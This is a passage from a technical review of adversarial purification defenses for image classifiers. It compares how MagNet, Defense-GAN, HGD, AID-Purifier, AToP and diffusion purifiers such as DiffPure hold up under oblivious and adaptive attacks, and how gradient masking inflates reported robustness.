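2. Another detector compares the classifier's probabilities for v with those for ae(v), and rejects the image if they differ too much.
3. If no detector objects, the reformer reconstructs the image and passes the result to the classifier.

The designers set each threshold by choosing what fraction of clean validation images they were willing to reject. For CIFAR-10, they chose 0.5% for the distance detector and 1% for each of two probability detectors. For MNIST, they used only distance detectors.

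The probability detector uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical lists of probabilities and grows as they differ. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked image of a cat the probabilities (0.10 cat, 0.90 dog) and gives its reconstruction (0.80 cat, 0.20 dog). The divergence is 0.275, so the detector would probably reject the image. If the reconstruction gets (0.15 cat, 0.85 dog) instead, it is still classified as a dog, but the divergence is only 0.003 and the image passes.

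This makes sense for detecting attacks, because a clean image should keep its label after reconstruction. As a check on purification, though, it tends to reject images that the reformer has just repaired and accept images that still get the wrong label. Here, MagNet uses the reconstructed image only to decide whether to accept the input. Neither kind of detector tests whether the image that finally reaches the classifier is safe to label.

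Meng and Chen also define MagNet's accuracy unusually, counting an attacked image as a success if either the classifier labels it correctly or a detector rejects it. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy was 93.7% under the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and 100% under FGSM at ε = 0.05. On clean images, where a rejection counts as an error, MagNet lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8%. Attacked images appear easier than clean ones because rejecting an attacked image counts as a success.

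In these tests the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet. When Meng and Chen computed the attack through a known reformer, without detectors, accuracy fell to about zero. They then chose one of eight autoencoders at random for each test, and accuracy was about 81% against an attacker who had targeted one of the eight. This is roughly what chance predicts, because the attacker had targeted the wrong autoencoder seven times out of eight, and accuracy in those cases was about 92%. Carlini and Wagner later broke MagNet without access to its parameters.

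Mu and colleagues' 2025 detector instead compares an image that the classifier labels "zebra" with a random training image that also received that label. It joins the two images' last-layer features into one list, and a small network decides whether they match. An adversarial "zebra" that began as a parrot should still have some parrot features, so it should match a real zebra less well than another real zebra does.

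The only attack used to train the detector was iterated FGSM at ε = 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, its accuracy with a ResNet-50 was 97.04% to 99.80%, depending on the attack and ε. Its lowest accuracy with any classifier was 89.36%, for AutoAttack on Inception v3 at ε = 4. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

Mu and colleagues did not test the detector on purified images. It might do better there than a detector that looks for noise, because a mislabelled purified image could still have features of its true class. But they warn that weak perturbations may be harder to detect, and the noise a purifier leaves behind is usually weak. The blur a purifier adds could also make the detector flag correctly labelled images, so it would need new tests and probably retraining.

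### What rejection does to accuracy and coverage

Coverage is the share of images for which the system gives an answer. Suppose a purifier lets the classifier label 700 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, and a checker rejects 90% of the failures and 5% of the good images. The checker then rejects 270 of the 300 failures and 35 of the 700 good images. The system answers for the remaining 695 images, a coverage of 69.5%, and labels 665 of them correctly and 30 incorrectly.

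Accuracy on the accepted images rises from 70% to 95.7%, and coverage falls from 100% to 69.5%. In general, with purifier accuracy p, catch rate r and false rejection rate f,

coverage = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r)

accuracy on accepted images = p(1 − f) / coverage

The same checker has quite different effects behind better and worse purifiers:

| Accuracy without checker | Coverage with checker | Accuracy on accepted images | Correct labels, as a share of all images |
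|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 69.5% | 95.7% | 66.5% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 86.4% | 38.0% |

The last column is always lower than the first, because a checker can withhold labels but can't correct them. MagNet's scoring rule would give the middle row an accuracy of 97%, because only 30 of the 1,000 attacked images get through with a wrong label. That figure is fair if the only aim is to avoid wrong labels, but it doesn't show that nearly a third of the images get no label.

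Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after the system rejects an image. A rejection may do little harm if a person can examine the image or a camera can take another. A system that has to act immediately needs a default action for rejected images. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working may achieve that by causing rejections.

The example also assumes fixed rates, which a deliberate attacker may be able to change. If every failure the attacker finds passes the checker, the catch rate drops to zero while the false rejections continue. In the middle row, accuracy on accepted images would then be 665 out of 965, or 68.9%, slightly worse than with no checker.

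### Failures the checker has not learned to recognise

A checker can only respond to differences that appear in the features it receives and that it has learned to use. For example, Hwang and colleagues trained AID-Purifier's discriminator on different attacks and measured accuracy under PGD on SVHN. Accuracy was 37.25% after training on PGD, 0.39% after training on DeepFool, and 1.16% after training on both. (The caption says the classifier was adversarially trained, but the 37.25% matches their result for the classifier without adversarial training.) Adding DeepFool to the PGD training set removed almost all the protection, so training on more kinds of attack doesn't necessarily make a better checker.

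Training on clean images alone avoids having to choose which attacks to train on, but it has a similar gap. Santhanam and Grnarova acknowledge that a discriminator may give high scores in regions where it was trained on neither real nor generated images. They rely on their observation that common attacks don't usually produce images in those regions. MagNet also trains without attacks, yet *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that it is less effective against attacks that keep the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values) small, even when the attacker doesn't know about the defense. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) is about this weakness.

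Zhou and colleagues came closest to directly testing a checker on purified images. They trained a detector to separate attacked images from clean ones by their local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many directions the data spread out in around a point. The detector flagged only 1.26% of the MNIST images and 8.48% of the CIFAR-10 images that their purifier had restored. They conclude that the restored images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

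This detector may be unable to distinguish purified images from clean ones, but the classifier still makes more errors on the purified images. After purification, the CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled 38.66% of images attacked with untargeted PGD, compared with 8.21% of clean images. Zhou and colleagues don't specify which attack they used to test the detector. If it was untargeted PGD, the detector caught at most 22% of the mislabelled images, even if every image it flagged was mislabelled. The result shows that an image can pass a detector and still be mislabelled, though a detector trained on purified images that the classifier gets wrong might catch more of them.

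A perfect checker would also be no easier to build than a perfect classifier, because it could be used to classify images. With two classes, cat and dog, an image whose "dog" label was rejected would have to be a cat. With more classes, one could propose each label in turn until the checker accepted one. An imperfect checker can still be useful if its mistakes differ from the classifier's, but one that takes input from the target classifier's layers, as AID-Purifier's does, probably makes some of the same mistakes.

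An attacker who knows about the checker can also include it in the attack. With A for the checker's estimate that something is wrong, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

L(c(g(x + δ)), y) − λA(g(x + δ))

The first term rewards a wrong label after purification, and the second penalises anything the checker would flag. If the purifier, classifier and checker are all differentiable, an attacker can optimise both terms at once with ordinary gradient steps. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector could be attacked this way, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

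## Do GAN purifiers withstand an attacker who knows about them?

GAN purifiers mostly don't withstand an attacker who knows about them. When researchers attacked the purifier and the classifier together, classifiers behind APE-GAN, MagNet and HGD misclassified essentially every image, and one behind Defense-GAN misclassified nearly half. Training the purifier on attacks against the whole system helps considerably. But the best results come from purifiers that also add randomness, and randomness makes a purifier harder to test.

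### One function with weaknesses of its own

A purifier g and a classifier c together form a single classifier, c(g(·)), which can have its own adversarial examples. These may differ from the images that fool c alone. Most of the accuracies reported so far were measured on images chosen to fool c rather than c(g(·)).

A purifier for the three-pixel classifier can pass that test perfectly and still fail. For the clean cat, (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), the second pixel minus the other two is −0.70, and FGSM raises this number by 3ε. Suppose the purifier measures how far this number is above −0.70, subtracts a third of that excess from the second pixel and adds a third to each of the others. It then turns the attacked cat back into exactly the clean one for any ε. At ε = 0.10, for example, it turns (0.40, 0.50, 0.50) back into (0.50, 0.40, 0.60).

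After purification, the score is 1.40 − x₂ − x₃. An attacker who knows this can brighten the second and third pixels by 0.25 each, giving (0.50, 0.65, 0.85). The difference is still −0.70, so the purifier returns the image unchanged. Its score is −0.10, so the classifier labels it "dog". The purifier helps somewhat, because fooling the purifier and classifier together takes a change of more than 0.20 per pixel, compared with about 0.07 for the classifier alone. But in the oblivious test, no ε appeared large enough to fool them.

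Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that an imperfect attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. APE-GAN had an error of 1.5% on MNIST under the CW-L2 attack, so its error against an attacker with full access could have been anywhere from 1.5% to 100%.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Full access to the defence doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Most attacks follow the gradient, so they can fail when a defence leaves no useful gradient, even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking.

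Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A slight change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. Someone who ran only PGD would wrongly report perfect robustness, when rounding has made the classifier easier to fool. Changing each pixel of the clean cat by 0.06 gives (0.44, 0.46, 0.54), which rounds to the misclassified picture (0.40, 0.50, 0.50). Without the purifier, the same change would leave a score of 0.04, which is still classified as "cat".

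*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes two other causes. A randomised defence gives a different gradient each time, so any single gradient may be misleading. A defence that runs a long computation can make the gradient vanish or explode, because the chain rule multiplies one factor per step. Defense-GAN runs 200 search steps in a row. If each step shrank the gradient by 5%, about 0.004% of it would be left. In all these cases the attacker can often get around the problem, for example by approximating the gradient or averaging it over the randomness.

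Some odd results are warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attacker with less access does better than one with more.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit at all still fails on some images.

Defense-GAN showed at least two of these signs. Transferred images did more damage than full-access attacks on Fashion-MNIST, and the unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack fooled at most 30% of images in the original tests. The purifier of Shi and colleagues showed another sign, because one-step FGSM was often stronger than multi-step PGD. Croce and colleagues later cut that purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

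*Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that all claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on masking their gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. Adversarial training did not mask its gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks at ε = 0.031.

### The re-evaluations

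The table compares accuracies from the original papers with accuracies under later attacks. The original figures are for the CW-L2 attack in the first three rows, for attacks using Inception v3 at ε = 4 in the HGD row, and for the worst of several attacks in the last row.

| Purifier and dataset | Attacker in the original test | Original accuracy | Later accuracy | Perturbation in the later test |
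|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN, CIFAR-10 | Unaware of the purifier | 69.5% | 0% | 0.72 on average (L2) |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | Unaware of the purifier | 93.7%, counting rejections | 0% | 0.45 on average (L2) |
| Defense-GAN, MNIST | Full access | 91.6–98.9% | 55% | Up to about 4.0 (L2) |
| HGD, ImageNet | Unaware of the purifier | 75.2% | 0% | Up to 4/255 (L∞) |
| AID-Purifier, CIFAR-10 | Unaware of the purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | Up to 8/255 (L∞) |

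The zeros for APE-GAN and MagNet come from *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, in which Carlini and Wagner caused every image to be classified as a randomly chosen wrong label. Their attack has no size limit, so the 100% success rate means little without the size of the perturbations. APE-GAN raised the average L2 size from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of 0.72 changes each value by about three of the 255 brightness steps. Carlini and Wagner give the increase as roughly 30% for every defence they tested, but for APE-GAN it was 67% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on MNIST.

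They also looked into why APE-GAN failed. The attacked images were on average 4.3 away from the originals, and APE-GAN's outputs were 5.8 away. The paper gives no dataset or scale for these distances, and they don't match the sizes above, so only their ratio is informative. Faint lines in the attacked digits also became more pronounced after purification, so the attack was causing the generator to distort the images further.

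MagNet's claim was more ambitious than APE-GAN's. Meng and Chen argued that MagNet would withstand an attacker who knew it was in place but didn't know its parameters. Carlini and Wagner attacked it under that condition by training their own autoencoders as a stand-in. The images that fooled the stand-in also fooled MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, despite the detectors, which were supposed to reject whatever the reformer couldn't repair. The average perturbation had to grow only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

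HGD is a differentiable network with no randomness, so its gradients are not masked, and Athalye and Carlini broke it with ordinary PGD. They could also make the classifier output whichever wrong label they chose, every time. This does not contradict Liao and colleagues, who claimed security only against attackers unaware of the defense.

The LID detector, which rated nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' purified images as clean, did badly even against attacks that didn't take it into account. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports that adversarial examples made only to fool the classifier with high confidence passed the detector 97% of the time, compared with 98% for unmodified images.

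### Defense-GAN: the principle and the practice

*Obfuscated Gradients* tested the idea behind Defense-GAN separately from its implementation. The first attack looked among the pictures the generator can produce for misclassified ones close to a given digit. A perfect search would return such pictures unchanged. The attack found one every time, so a perfect Defense-GAN would have 0% accuracy against it. These pictures needed an average distortion of 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for the unprotected classifier.

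The real search makes errors that tend to undo the first attack. A second attack accounted for these errors and lowered accuracy to 55% with distortions of up to 0.0051 per pixel, or about 4.0 in ordinary L2. That is almost three times the average distortion needed without a purifier, so Defense-GAN does provide some protection here, but only because of the search's errors.

Defense-GAN's true accuracy is probably below 55%. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, attacked it themselves and measured 44.0% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 and 36.5% under CW-L2. Ilyas and colleagues report breaking Defense-GAN under the same 0.0051 limit by combining a search of the generator's range with averaging over the random restarts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also credits them with breaking it.

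### Purifiers that weaken a robust classifier

A purifier can reduce the accuracy that an adversarially trained classifier keeps under a strong attack. An ordinary classifier's accuracy under such an attack is already near zero, so a purifier can't reduce it much.

AID-Purifier is the clearest case. Hwang and colleagues tested it with an adaptive attack that left out the purification steps. Croce and colleagues included those steps in their attack, using 1,000 images per dataset and adversarially trained classifiers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

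| Dataset | Classifier alone | With AID-Purifier, attack on the classifier | With AID-Purifier, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 18.2 |
| SVHN | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 |

On the first two datasets, the purifier helps against an attacker who doesn't know about it but hurts against one who does. On SVHN it still helps against an attacker who knows about it, but the classifier there was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can reach more than 40%.

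"Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses" tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure on each incoming image, and found that all nine were less robust than their original papers had reported. Four of them weakened a classifier that was already robust. Against an attack that used only the predicted labels, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the anti-adversary layer of Alfarra and colleagues.

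Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found the same problem in purifiers closer to those in this report. They put HGD, NRP and APE-G (apparently a version of APE-GAN) in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked each purifier and classifier together. Adding a purifier could significantly reduce robustness, which they call the "robustness degradation effect". They present the results as charts.

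In this experiment, NRP, a feature-guided GAN purifier, did poorly against an adaptive attack when placed in front of a robust classifier. RDP did better in its designers' own adaptive test, but the attack there was fairly weak. The NRP experiment did not include CAFD, and the CAFD error rates given earlier all come from attacks on the classifier alone.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the purifier is fragile. In one example, an adaptive attack moved images an average of 7.51 from the originals (in L1), and purification increased this to 18.68. An adversarially trained classifier tolerates perturbations up to a certain size, and a purifier that enlarges them can push the image past that limit. The rounding purifier also enlarged a change, from 0.06 to 0.10.

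### Training on attacks against both networks

The natural response is to give the purifier the kind of training that makes classifiers robust. Li and colleagues did this with an autoencoder. They keep the classifier's weights fixed and choose the purifier's weights to minimise the average of

max L(c(g(x + δ)), y) + λ · d(g(x), x), with the maximum taken over all δ within the limit ε

The first term is the loss of the whole pipeline under attack. The second, weighted by λ, compares a purified clean image with the original. Each update to the purifier changes which images fool the pipeline, so the attack has to be recomputed throughout training, whereas HGD's training images stayed fixed.

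On MNIST, Li and colleagues set λ to 0, so nothing in the loss requires the output to look like a digit. The purifier then amounts to extra trainable layers at the front of the classifier. For CIFAR-10 they used λ = 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and every attack targets the full system.

| Test | No defence | HGD | Defense-GAN | Li's autoencoder | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
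| MNIST, clean | 99.6 | 98.3 | 92.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| MNIST, PGD (ε = 0.3) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 44.0 | 94.8 | 97.2 |
| MNIST, CW-L2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 82.7 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 89.2 | 83.3 | – | 63.5 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD (ε = 8/255) | 10.4 | 9.7 | – | 43.6 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-10, CW-L2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Against PGD, the autoencoder performs far better than HGD and nearly as well as adversarial training, but it lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by almost 26 points.

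The CW-L2 rows are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues mention no limit on the size of the perturbations, and an unlimited attack should fool any classifier. The 0.2% on CIFAR-10 is therefore expected, and the 82.7% on MNIST probably means that the attack, which ran for at most 1,000 steps, got stuck. Li and colleagues instead conclude from these rows that the autoencoder withstands L2 attacks on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

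The autoencoder keeps some of a purifier's modularity, since it can also protect classifiers it was not trained with. Li and colleagues trained it with one MNIST classifier and then used it with four others. Under PGD attack, accuracy was 88.2% to 90.9% for the three convolutional networks and 71.8% for a fully connected network. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised the fully connected network's accuracy to 85.4%. They did not try this on CIFAR-10.

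Zhou and colleagues first retrained APE-G and HGD, with their losses unchanged, on attacks against the full pipeline. Robustness improved significantly, so the choice of training images explains part of the problem, but some degradation remained. They then designed JATP (joint adversarial training based pre-processing). Like SSP, its training attack maximises the distance between internal features of the attacked and clean images, but it takes those features from the purifier and classifier combined, so the attack changes as the purifier learns.

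JATP's training target, the adversarial risk, counts an image once if the attacked version gets the wrong label, and again if the clean version was already wrong and the attack changes the label. If the pipeline labels a cat image "dog" when clean and "truck" when attacked, the image counts twice. A pixel loss keeps the output close to the clean image, which should help the purifier work with other classifiers. Zhou and colleagues report that JATP reduces the degradation for several target classifiers.

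### AToP

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, combine this kind of training with a GAN and deliberate damage to the image. Lin also led the work on robust diffusion purifiers cited at the start. The pipeline is

image → random transform t → purifier g → classifier c → label

The transform destroys part of the perturbation along with part of the picture, and the purifier fills in what is missing. The GAN version uses DeepFill, an inpainting network, which Lin and colleagues start from pretrained weights. They tried three transforms:

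- RT1 blanks out random square patches, each an eighth of the image's width.
- RT2 adds Gaussian noise and then blanks out patches.
- RT3 adds noise and makes four copies with different patches missing. It assembles the output from the filled-in patches only, so the purifier redraws every pixel.

Fine-tuning leaves the classifier alone and updates the purifier to reduce

D(x′) − D(g(t(x′))) + ‖x′ − g(t(x′))‖₁ + λ · max CE(y, c(g(t(x′))))

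averaged over the training images. Here x′ = x + δ is the attacked image, D is the discriminator's score, CE is the ordinary classification loss and λ is 0.1. The maximum is over δ, and Lin and colleagues approximate it with one-step FGSM. The discriminator terms reward realistic output and the last term rewards the correct label.

As printed, AToP's pixel term oddly compares the output with the attacked image rather than the clean one, so the purifier could minimise it by copying the perturbation perfectly. Lin and colleagues seem to accept this, since they write that the purifier may reconstruct perturbations as long as the classification stays correct. Like HGD, AToP is trained to restore the label rather than the clean pixels.

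Fine-tuning raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 59.57% to 72.85% at an L∞ limit of 8/255, and from 63.69% to 80.47% at an L2 limit of 0.5. Accuracy on clean images was 90.62%. The purifier also protected against attacks it had not been trained on. With a ResNet-50 classifier, its accuracy was 56.4% under an attack that displaces pixels, compared with 4.8% for a classifier adversarially trained on L∞ perturbations.

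Lin and colleagues tested on 512 randomly chosen images, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about four points. The gains from fine-tuning are much larger than that margin, but AToP's 2.2-point lead over a diffusion purifier with the same classifier is within it.

The ablations show how much of the robustness comes from the transform. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning, using a ResNet-18 classifier and 20-step PGD attacks. Lin and colleagues describe the L∞ attack as aimed at the classifier. The L2 attack averages its gradients over the random transforms.

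| Transform | Clean images | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | PGD with averaging, L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT1 | 93.36 → 93.36 | 0.00 → 36.72 | 15.04 → 22.46 |
| RT2 | 84.18 → 90.04 | 70.90 → 84.57 | 63.09 → 68.75 |
| RT3 | 75.98 → 80.02 | 70.70 → 72.07 | 26.17 → 41.60 |

In the last column, switching from RT1 to RT2 adds over 46 points, and fine-tuning adds between 6 and 15. Adversarially training the purifier therefore helps, but most of the best version's improvement comes from noise and missing patches. With RT1, the fine-tuned purifier scored 91.99% under FGSM but only 36.72% under PGD, so without added noise it had largely learned to handle the attack it was trained on.

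RT3 redraws every pixel, so it should remove the most noise. Before fine-tuning, it does about as well as RT2 in the L∞ column, but it falls surprisingly far behind in the L2 column. The two columns differ in more than the averaging, but a defence that looks strong until the attacker accounts for its randomness fits the pattern of gradient masking.

Even RT2's 68.75% may be too high. The same attack left 69.92% after ten steps, so accuracy was still falling slowly when the attack stopped. *Obfuscated Gradients* used 100 to 10,000 steps. Croce and colleagues also caution that attacks developed for fixed networks, including AutoAttack, can be unreliable on defences that change at test time. AToP is probably much more robust than APE-GAN or HGD, but its exact accuracy under a strong attack is uncertain. All the figures above come from its designers.

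AToP does show that GANs have a practical advantage in speed. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with the GAN purifier and 144 minutes with a diffusion model.

### When the attacker doesn't know

Purifiers generally do very well until attackers take them into account, according to *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Purifiers could still be useful against attackers who don't, such as someone reusing adversarial images made for other networks.

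This use makes the most sense with an ordinary classifier that the owner can't retrain. The classifier's accuracy under a strong attack is already close to zero, so the owner loses little if an attacker who knows about the purifier gets past it. The purifier adds some computation and lowers accuracy on clean images, though for HGD on ImageNet the drop was only half a percentage point.

The attack on MagNet showed that keeping the purifier's parameters secret is not enough. The defence can hold only if the attacker doesn't know about the purifier, or at least can't build anything similar. In Athalye and Carlini's experience, defences that fail under full access tend to fail under limited access too. Purifiers trained on the whole pipeline may be an exception. When the attacker could only query the system and train a substitute, Li's autoencoder kept 60.9% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, close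 to its 63.5% on clean images.

Adding a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier is riskier. AID-Purifier raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.3% to 56.0% against attacks on the classifier alone, but lowered it to 43.8% against attacks on both the classifier and the purifier. If a share q of the attacks target both, average accuracy with the purifier is 56.0 − 12.2q percent, which is higher than 49.3% as long as q is below about 55%. This calculation treats q as fixed, but q would probably rise the longer the purifier was in use, because an attacker who can keep trying and see the results has a reason to switch methods when the first one stops working.

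## Do diffusion purifiers also leave adversarial noise behind?

Diffusion purifiers very probably leave adversarial noise behind too. Most recent purifiers use diffusion models because they generate more realistic and varied images than GANs and are trained to remove noise. But under strong tests, attacks still fool the classifier behind a standard diffusion purifier on more than half of CIFAR-10 images.

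### Hiding the perturbation in noise

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which set the pattern for later diffusion purifiers. The paper links the weak results of earlier purifiers to shortcomings in their generative models. GANs, for example, suffer from mode collapse, where the generator learns to produce only some of the kinds of image in its training data.

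To train a diffusion model, the designer adds Gaussian noise to clean images at many strengths and trains a network to predict the noise, using the squared difference between the predicted and added noise as the loss. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time. Training uses no attacked images and no classifier, so one model can protect many classifiers.

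DiffPure works in two stages. It first mixes the attacked image x + δ with Gaussian noise n:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · (x + δ) + √(1 − α(t*)) · n

The noise level t* ranges from 0 to 1, and α(t*) falls from 1 to almost 0 as t* rises. The diffusion model then works back from level t* to 0 in many small steps, adding a little randomness at each one. The result goes to the classifier.

With the noise schedule that Lee and Kim (2023) used in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, t* = 0.1 gives an α of about 0.90, which shrinks the pixel values by 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually work on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, where ε = 8/255 becomes 0.063, so the noise is typically about five times as large as the perturbation at any one value.

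The added noise hides the perturbation less well than it seems to. On a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation would still move the score of the equal-weights linear classifier about ten times as far as the noise typically does. The denoising stage therefore has to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images get steadily closer as t* rises, but the two become practically identical only when the diffusion noise has destroyed the picture as well.

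### How much noise to add

If t* is too small, much of the perturbation survives. If t* is too large, the added noise also destroys the content that determines the label, and the model replaces it with plausible content that may belong to another class. In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* rose, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.1 for L∞ attacks at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 0.15 for ε = 4/255 on ImageNet.

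They also prove an upper limit on how far the purified image can be from the clean one. It holds with high probability and has the form

‖purified − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + (two terms that grow with t*)

The limit is never smaller than ‖δ‖, so the theorem doesn't promise that purification brings the image any closer to the original.

An attack can also succeed without leaving any noise in the output. Suppose the three-pixel world contains only two clean pictures, the cat (0.50, 0.40, 0.60) and the dog (0.30, 0.60, 0.40). An attacker with ε = 0.08 changes the cat to (0.42, 0.48, 0.52), which the classifier labels "dog". A purifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each pixel and returns whichever clean picture is closer. It returns the dog 4% of the time when given the clean cat and 36% of the time when given the attacked cat. With a standard deviation of 0.30, these rates rise to 28% and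 45%.

This purifier would do best with no noise, because the attacked picture is still closer to the cat. A real diffusion model can produce far more pictures, including slightly perturbed ones, so it needs some noise to break up the perturbation.

### A comparison with GANs

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with purifiers built on StyleGAN2, a strong image generator, under the same attack. The classifier had to detect eyeglasses in CelebA-HQ portraits, and the attack had an L∞ limit of ε = 16/255. The GAN purifiers found a latent code for the attacked image using a search, an encoder, or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

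| Purifier | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| GAN with search | 97.76 | 10.80 |
| GAN with encoder and search | 99.37 | 26.37 |
| GAN with encoder | 93.95 | 75.00 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.5 | 93.77 | 90.63 |

The GANs that used a search kept more accuracy on clean images but did far worse under attack. This is probably because the search matches the incoming pixels closely, including the attacker's changes.

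DiffPure's lead over the best GAN is large, but the attack used, BPDA+EOT, may have favoured it. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real purifier but replaces it with something simpler when computing the gradient, usually by assuming that its output equals its input. EOT (expectation over transformation) averages the gradient over several random runs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, so the assumption works badly for them.

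### Stronger attacks, lower accuracy

For its other tests, DiffPure used gradients from the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation instead of storing every denoising step. The accuracy of these gradients depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients directly through a denoising process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 runs of the purifier.

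On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 81.45% under BPDA. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Lee and Kim did not test the GAN purifiers for CelebA-HQ, so it is unclear how much of DiffPure's lead on that dataset would remain.

The original DiffPure tests relied on AutoAttack, which was also weaker than PGD. With Lee and Kim's gradients, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, down from the 70.64% in the original paper. That paper had also reported a lead of more than five points over adversarial training without extra data. Under PGD, the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture in Lee and Kim's comparison kept 66.01%, about 19 points more than DiffPure. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, with a ResNet-50, the two approaches were almost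 level, at 39.11% for adversarial training and 38.71% for DiffPure.

Lee and Kim also put a diffusion purifier in front of classifiers that were already robust. One classifier's accuracy fell from 69.03% with no purifier to 58.24% at t* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. AID-Purifier had a similar effect on robust classifiers. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining DiffPure with adversarial training helped, but they used the weaker adjoint gradients.

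Some of DiffPure's measured robustness also depends on randomness. In the original tests, a version with no fresh randomness during denoising had 39.86% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.64% for the normal version. Because randomness can mask gradients, this comparison doesn't show how much of the perturbation either version removed.

### Signs of what remains

GDMP provides some of the clearest evidence that a diffusion purifier can preserve a perturbation. It uses a similarity measure to guide each denoising step towards the input image, so that the content is kept. Lee and Kim tested GDMP with and without this guidance on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

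| Guidance towards the incoming image | Clean images (%) | PGD with averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 38.44 |
| Squared pixel error | 89.96 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity | 93.75 | 6.88 |

Of the three versions, those that preserved the input better had higher clean accuracy but lower accuracy under attack. As with Defense-GAN's search, matching the incoming image more closely also means matching the attacker's changes. Under BPDA, all three scored between 74.02% and 75.59%, so that attack almost completely hid the problem.

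*Adversarial Purification via Super Resolution and Diffusion* bases the design of its purifier, PuriFlow, on a layer-by-layer test of diffusion. The paper attacks a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 100 steps of PGD, purifies the attacked images with different amounts of diffusion, and compares their VGG-19 activations with those of the clean images at eight layers. Adding more noise before denoising did little to restore activations in the early layers, which respond to edges and fine texture.

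Liao and colleagues found a different pattern in their pixel-guided denoiser, where a small remaining error grew towards the top of the classifier. In a diffusion purifier, much of the early-layer difference may be detail that the model has removed or added. Diffusion also damages clean photographs. In the PuriFlow paper's examples, the classifier labelled a purified photograph of a bubble "obelisk" and one of a terrapin "mud turtle". The layer test cannot distinguish this damage from leftover perturbation.

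PuriFlow's remedy is to enlarge the attacked image with a super-resolution network and shrink it again before applying diffusion. One of the networks tested, ESRGAN, is itself a GAN, trained partly with a VGG-based representation loss. The table shows ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 under a PGD attack on the classifier alone, at ε = 4/255.

| Processing before classification | Clean images (%) | Attacked images (%) | Seconds per image |
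|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13 | 0.00 | almost 0 |
| Super-resolution | 73.68 | 30.70 | 0.01 |
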